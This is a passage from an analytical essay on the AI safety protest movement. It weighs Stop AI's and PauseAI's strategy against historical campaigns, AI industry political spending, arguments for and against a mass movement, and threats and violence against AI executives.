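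They can also mistake attention for success. In the 1980s, American students built replica shantytowns on campuses to make universities sell investments linked to South Africa. The tactic spread quickly, but colleges with shantytowns divested more slowly than colleges without them, according to *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020). The shantytowns may not have caused the delay, since students had more reason to build them where colleges resisted divesting.

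### The 3.5% rule

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth later noticed that every nonviolent campaign in the data that mobilised at least 3.5% of the population succeeded. Stop AI based its plan on this finding. It intends to "hit that 3.5% population threshold" in the United States through protest and civil disobedience, then help people in China and Russia do the same. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes Stop AI's website as still promising that nonviolent movements can win "quickly" if enough people cooperate.

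The campaigns in the data were trying to bring down a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Matthews, who supports Extinction Rebellion but criticises it for relying on the same rule, points out that the data include no nonviolent campaign from the United States or Britain. Even the American civil rights movement is missing. Stop AI calls the American government "tyrannical" for failing to protect people from AI, but demanding regulation is still different from demanding that the government fall. Asked in 2016 whether the findings applied to causes such as opposition to nuclear weapons, Chenoweth answered, "we don't know yet".

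The difference matters because these campaigns win when police stop obeying a ruler, who cannot stay in power without them. In Serbia in 2000, for example, police ignored an order to fire on crowds demanding that Slobodan Milošević step down. If police refused to clear a blockade outside OpenAI, the company would continue training its models in data centres elsewhere. The nearest equivalent would be engineers refusing to work, as some at Google threatened to do over Project Maven.

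The rule has also weakened as a description of revolutions. Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024) reports that an uprising in Bahrain failed although more than 6% of the population took part, and that most successful movements never reached 3.5%. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that the success rate of civil resistance fell from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010. Rupert Read, then a spokesman for Extinction Rebellion, argued that the movements that passed the threshold had never aimed for it, and reached it by setting out to win over their country.

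In any case, AI campaigners are nowhere near mobilising 3.5% of the population. That would be nearly 12 million people in the United States and about 2.4 million in Britain, where the highest count for November's march in London was about 1,000. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* puts PauseAI's supporters and volunteers in the thousands, across more than 15 countries. More encouragingly for them, European campaigners helped stop GM crops with small groups of activists.

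### AI compared with older technologies

| | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Fossil fuels | GM crops | Human cloning | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at stake | Some, for contractors | Modest and falling | Vast | Large, for a few firms | Almost none | Vast |
| Developers | A few governments | A handful of large firms | Thousands of firms | A few large firms | A few laboratories | A few companies |
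| Military value | Very high | Little | High | Little | Little | High |
| Visible harm | Hiroshima, fallout | Ozone hole | Heat, floods, dirty air | None proven from eating them | Dead and deformed animals | Some, but no mass deaths |
| Verification | Missiles easier than warheads | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Easy, by testing seeds | Hard in a secret laboratory | Easy to find data centres, hard to see what they run |
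| Substitutes | Conventional forces, in part | Yes | Increasingly | Ordinary crops | IVF and donors | Existing and narrower AI, in part |
| Time available | Decades | Decades | Decades, with growing harm | A few years | Decades before Dolly | Disputed, perhaps a few years |

**Nuclear weapons** resemble AI most in the fear of falling behind a rival. PauseAI expects no company or country to stop alone. Neither superpower would have stopped alone either, but the two eventually agreed to limits. The comparison is weakest on when the disaster happens. A warhead can sit unused for decades, so governments could dismantle most of theirs long after building them. If a superintelligence escapes human control, building it may be enough to cause the disaster, and a treaty signed afterwards would be useless.

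Governments had only a few large producers of **CFCs** to deal with, as they do with AI. But DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, while AI companies have no alternative product with as much promise as superintelligence.

Fossil fuels are the most discouraging precedent because they match AI in how much money is at stake and how widely people use them. There is more reason for optimism about AI, mainly because it has few developers. A pause would also let people keep the AI they already have, whereas cutting emissions means replacing cars and boilers.

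**Human cloning** shows that governments can ban something before anyone has done it, which is what campaigners want for superintelligence. But hardly anyone stood to profit from cloning a person, and a secret laboratory that broke the ban would have endangered only a few women and babies, rather than everyone on Earth.

**GM crops** are a better match commercially, since Europeans restrained powerful companies even though the crops had caused no proven disaster. In 2023, *Efficacy of AI Activism* judged that the biotechnology industry had probably lobbied harder than AI companies were doing then. That advantage for AI activists has shrunk since the AI industry began funding its political network, Leading the Future. Geography weakens the comparison most. Europe could keep the crops out of its fields while America grew them, but *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*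 argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so a treaty would have to be global.

Most of the older movements also had a shocking event to point to. In mid-2025 Waging Nonviolence noted that AI had not yet had one, and that its dangers might not become fully visible until it was too late to act. Since then, the Hugging Face break-in and public warnings from Anthropic researchers have brought hundreds of people onto the streets, but not millions. The shock can also come from outside the technology, as mad cow disease did in the GM case.

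Time may be the biggest difference. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and seven between Forsberg's call for a freeze and the INF Treaty. Clinton's ban on federal money for human cloning and the postponement of Harvard's balloon flight took only weeks, but one president or one committee could make those decisions. If superintelligence is only two or three years away, campaigners need a global agreement much faster than either treaty was reached.

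### Abolition

Activists also cite the British campaign against the slave trade, and the comparison is encouraging in some ways. The trade was very profitable, and its defenders warned that if Britain gave it up, France would take it over, much as people now say about China and AI. Parliament abolished the trade anyway, and the navy then spent decades intercepting other countries' slave ships.

But the campaign took 20 years to end the slave trade. Slavery itself remained legal in most British colonies until 1834, and many of the people freed that year had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation and paid the people they had enslaved nothing. At the same pace, a campaign that began with PauseAI in 2023 would win its first major law in 2043.

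### Data centres

AI is easier to restrain than most software because it depends on large data centres. Companies train the most capable models on huge numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that satellites can photograph and that need their own power lines. Stop AI wants governments to track this hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and PauseAI UK relies on the small number of chip suppliers to make a pause enforceable. Slave ships were similarly hard to hide from a navy, because carrying hundreds of people across an ocean requires a large vessel.

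The comparison with missiles is less exact. An inspector who counts missiles knows what they are for, but a data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Somebody can also copy a finished model onto ordinary drives and take it elsewhere.

Better methods also reduce the number of chips a given model needs. If the number halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Stop AI expects something like this, so it would ban models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and then lower the limit to 10¹². Stop AI seems to have confused a total with a speed in the second figure, since it compares it to the power of an IBM computer that did 80 trillion calculations per second. A modern phone can do 10¹² calculations in about a second. A limit that low would cover almost every neural network, including many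 that people could train at home, where inspectors would not find them.

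## Would a mass movement make AI safer?

Some people who badly want safer AI oppose building a mass movement for it, partly because a slogan can't convey a policy as complicated as a training limit that must be lowered whenever methods improve. Others think only a mass movement can overcome the industry's money and political access. The two sides largely agree about the danger and disagree mostly about tactics.

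### The case for a movement

Social Change Lab, the British group that ran the petition trial, made the general case in a 2025 report, *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* Transformer quotes its complaint that most advocacy on AI safety has been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The report argues that movements suit a technology that changes quickly and affects many parts of life. Two American organisers, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First and John Sherman of the nonprofit GuardRail Now, add an argument about leverage:

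1. The public wants more caution than AI companies are showing.
2. Experts can recommend caution, but they cannot make a company or a politician pay for ignoring them.
3. Customers, workers, investors and voters can.
4. So experts need these people as allies, and should take up the harms that already worry them.

Sherman, who spent decades in television and video production, gave Transformer the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about his office's new AI policies, and a developer is building a data centre behind the local school. One child spends her time on ChatGPT, and another wants to leave college and work in construction. None of them needs to have heard of superintelligence to join a campaign. Sherman's own main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to "take side roads" to reach that issue. McCoy says Congress will pass laws on AI whether or not safety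 experts take part, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape those laws.

California offers some support for the second premise. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models. Geoffrey Hinton and other leading scientists backed it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less of companies. Experts got part of what they wanted, but only after the industry had defeated the stronger version. It is less clear that a movement would have saved the bill, since polls already showed that most Californians supported it.

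A member of the Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, listed five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. The writer thought most people were then more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. The grievance is much more widespread now. The political system may also be more open to change, since Democrats won control of Congress in November. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped them. But no campaigner against AI has anything like Greta Thunberg's reach.

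### What the industry's money bought

McCoy says persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and political influence. The usual example of that influence is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main opponent is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Both work mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

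The first three rows below come from the writer Molly White's tracker, in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The last row gives each network's own claim, from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8m | $12.9m |
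| Spent on races | $37.6m | $23.3m |
| Number of races | 50 | 14 |
| Raised in total, by its own account | over $140m (April) | over $80m (June) |

The tracker's figures for Public First stop on 22 October. The total for money raised must be incomplete, because Public First's committees had spent far more than that. Each network also includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot check the larger totals.

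Safety advocates can compete with one set of AI investors on election spending, largely because another AI company, Anthropic, funds them. By late June, groups that Fortune (2026) calls "pro-safety" had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from "pro-innovation" groups. Anthropic's funding does little for safety advocates' independence, because the company is part of the industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes it among the AI companies and executives that gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms.

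Neither network got much for its money. The biggest contest was the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was running. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November Leading the Future's candidate for the Senate in South Carolina lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

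The retreat before November may be better evidence of public influence than the defeats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance specialists told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. If so, public anger limited what the industry's money could do, though most of that anger was about data centres and jobs, and no safety movement had organised it. The money may still deter legislators who saw what Bores went through from trying to regulate AI.

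### The case against

Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued in September 2025 that such a movement would probably do more harm than good. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants policies that make AI safer. His argument has five steps:

1. Useful safety policies change as the technology changes, but a movement cannot easily change its demands.
2. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so supporters cannot tell whether they are winning.
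3. Without stable demands or visible progress, the movement will drift towards more popular causes.
4. Politicians will discount public support if they think someone has manufactured it.
5. The movement's mistakes will damage experts who work on the same problem.

Leicht notes that a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for a limit of 10²⁵ calculations, would already have been unworkable when he wrote. A movement can avoid this by demanding an institution that writes and updates the rules, as the Sanders and Casar bill does. A demand can also be useful without being good policy. The nuclear freeze would have made a poor treaty, but it helped push Reagan to negotiate. Leicht is right about the details, though, because a movement can demand inspections but will struggle to tell whether inspectors are checking the right things.

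His point about invisible progress is harder to answer. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, so they could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing sight of their goal. AI campaigners have no such count, and some apparent victories could make matters worse. If public pressure stopped a company from releasing its most capable models, the company could keep using them internally, where outsiders would learn less about them. Many people stopped protesting after the 1963 test ban, which is a discouraging precedent. Campaigners could count the models that outside evaluators examine before release, but a company might pass more examinations without becoming safer.

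Leicht expects the movement to turn into an "everything bagel" of populist causes. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, has a similar worry. He told Transformer that allies who understand AI poorly would overwhelm the safety advocates, and cited the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. The November ballot measures fit this prediction, since they limited data centres but did not address superintelligence.

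But concern about extinction persists in populist politics. Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career attacking billionaires, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, at the institute's offices in February 2026. Seven months later he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. He is only one politician, and relying on him could make AI safety a left-wing cause, as happened to American environmentalism. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US wants to avoid this "at all costs".

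McCoy's allies also argue that extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so people concerned about it have little to lose by joining a coalition. That is true of public opinion, but experts who are already helping to draft a bill have more to lose, because negotiators could trade away their clause on catastrophic risk for a limit on data centres.

The warning about manufactured support, or astroturfing, depends on how politicians interpret protests. In Leicht's example, a politician doesn't care much about the votes of 5,000 activists but sees the activists as a sign of a broader mood. If donors recruited those activists, they are a much weaker sign. He also reports that senior Trump officials watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can link to the main funders.

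But opponents make this accusation whether or not it is fair. Kevin O'Leary blamed China for local campaigns against data centres, and the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed warnings about AI as propaganda paid for with "dark money". Real movements also have organisers and donors. Earth Day had a senator, a national office and money from labour organisations. Leicht's argument is a good reason for campaigners to disclose who funds them, which the industry does not always do. Citation Needed reports that Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, runs "grassroots" campaigns without having to disclose its donors.

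Leicht predicts that a mass movement would hurt the experts' credibility. He recalls how badly the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried hurt the field, and expects protests to get more coverage than that did. In the fifteen months since he wrote, the protests have grown, but AI safety experts seem to have gained influence. Illinois has passed its audit law, and Anthropic has let METR's staff inside. The experts might have gained even more without the protests. The prediction also remains largely untested, because the protests have drawn only a few hundred marchers, too few to count as a mass movement.

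### Narrow groups instead

Leicht would prefer a variety of organisations that each represent one group of people or work on one issue. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by supporting laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Others could speak for workers worried about their jobs or artists worried about copyright. A group with one concern is harder for other causes to take over, and if it embarrasses itself, people are less likely to blame alignment researchers.

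The Hollywood writers show how effective a narrow group can be. Encode has also worked on catastrophic risk, sponsoring SB 1047 and SB 53. But being a narrow group did not protect Encode from suspicion. In 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, subpoenaed Encode for information about its funding and any links to Musk.

Narrow groups also tend to stop once they get what they want. An actor whose contract protects her digital replica has no reason, as an actor, to care whether a company trains a more dangerous model. Leicht himself warns that politicians can satisfy people who "want AI regulation" with laws that do little for safety, and a collection of narrow groups would make this easier.

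In practice his plan and McCoy's overlap, because both rely on people who already have their own reasons to organise. He and McCoy disagree about whether these groups should also campaign together against catastrophic risk. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, told Transformer that the climate movement can hold very different groups together because they all want to slow and reverse global heating. She is unsure whether groups concerned with AI could find a common aim, but suggests they meet regularly and try.

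### Who defeated the ban on state AI laws?

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House had passed a ten-year version in May. AI companies and their investors wanted to avoid fifty different sets of rules, so the vote was a clear defeat for much of the industry.

Steve Bannon, a right-wing populist, campaigned against the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort to remove it, partly to protect a state law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and unions. PauseAI campaigned too, but Leicht says its contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's.

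Leicht thinks the campaign worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine. He argues that if safety donors had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the ban could have used this to dismiss the calls from voters. People who want a movement can draw the opposite lesson, that the industry lost as soon as its critics had large constituencies behind them.

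Both readings are incomplete. The governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, so their opposition was not public pressure. Bannon is a professional organiser, so his campaign was hardly spontaneous, but he already had an audience that Republican senators had reason to fear. The episode therefore supports both McCoy's view that constituencies matter and Leicht's view that safety advocates do not have to build their own.

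The margin also exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Shortly before the vote, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, to keep a five-year version with exceptions, but she then withdrew her support. Once the ban was certain to lose, Cruz himself voted to remove it. A weaker ban might well have survived if Blackburn had kept to the deal.

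It was also an easy cause to unite around, because people who wanted completely different AI laws could agree that states should be free to pass them. A coalition for a particular safety law would have to agree on the law's contents. The victory was also not final. The Brennan Center (2025) reported that the ban's backers were already planning another attempt, and Leading the Future launched the month after the vote. Congress left a similar ban out of its defence bill that December, but Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

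### Do confrontational protesters help the moderates?

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's most confrontational members help or harm its moderates. In 2022 the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg tested it in experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group that used extreme tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. A group with extreme demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

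Real protests provide some evidence too. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Researchers, including some from Social Change Lab, surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change was small, and other news that month could have contributed to it.

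Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, was unpopular and said it had failed. According to Transformer, the Lab credits the group's protests with massively raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. It is easier to believe that the protests raised the issue's profile than that moderate groups won the policy changes, because energy bills soared in 2022 and gave the government a strong reason of its own to insulate homes.

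Violent protest has a worse record. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones increased the Democratic vote nearby, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. To isolate the effect of rioting, he used the Earth Day study's method and compared places by how much rain fell after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968.

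These findings all come from studies of other causes. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart, but doubts that people would do so in AI safety, where a movement and the policy organisations might share funders. Most people have barely heard of Stop AI or PauseAI, and don't know that Stop AI breaks the law while PauseAI forbids doing so. Blocking OpenAI's doors could still help the moderates by getting AI safety into the news, but an attack on an AI executive would probably hurt all of them.

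### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices over an alleged threat from a person said to be a senior member of Stop AI. A more serious incident followed before dawn on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. His arrest does not establish guilt. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house, and released them while they investigated.

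PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". AI safety researchers also quickly condemned the attack, but many strangers on social media celebrated it. Their reaction suggests that much of the hostility to AI executives has little to do with arguments about extinction, and would exist without a safety movement.

Transformer argues that organising gives angry people something better to do than turn to violence. Climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without setting off a wave of attacks on oil executives. Others worry that if people hear often enough that a few named executives are about to kill everyone, someone will decide violence is justified. Sherman's own rhetoric has added to this worry. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which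 he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the language.

The 34 messages do not settle the argument. If the allegations are true, contact with a nonviolent group did not stop the man, but this does not show that the group encouraged him, or how many others it has calmed. The number of attackers could rise or fall as a movement grows. If the number of people who believe that AI companies may kill everyone rose from one million to ten million, the share who turn violent would have to fall by nine-tenths to keep the number of attackers the same. Organising might not achieve that. But campaigners could not keep the number of believers at one million by staying silent, because senior researchers at the companies now give such warnings too. Campaigners have more control over their language and how quickly they report a threat.

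### Safer or more democratic?

A movement could lower the risk from AI without making decisions about it more democratic. PauseAI UK's plan calls for 10,000 relentless volunteers, about one in every 7,000 people in Britain. If they won a halt that most voters opposed, everyone might be safer, but a small organised minority would have got its way, as the sugar industry does.

The public could also gain power without becoming safer. In November, voters in dozens of American towns had a direct say over data centres, while companies went on training models elsewhere. People who had heard both sides might choose faster development because they wanted new medicines sooner. A supporter of the argument from consent would have to accept that choice, at least if everyone at risk had a part in it, but someone whose only aim is to prevent extinction would not have to.

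Whether protest makes politics more democratic also depends on who already has influence. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future's super PACs raised, or about 93%. Marchers may be a poor sample of the public, but they add to the number of people politicians hear from, and most of them could not donate millions of dollars.

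Campaigners could pursue both aims by demanding a procedure for public decisions as well as a particular result. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence came close by making strong public support a condition for lifting its proposed ban. A binding vote or an assembly with real power would let the public give or withhold that support, and the demand would still apply if training methods improved. Campaigners would then have to say what they would do if the public heard their warnings and voted to go ahead.
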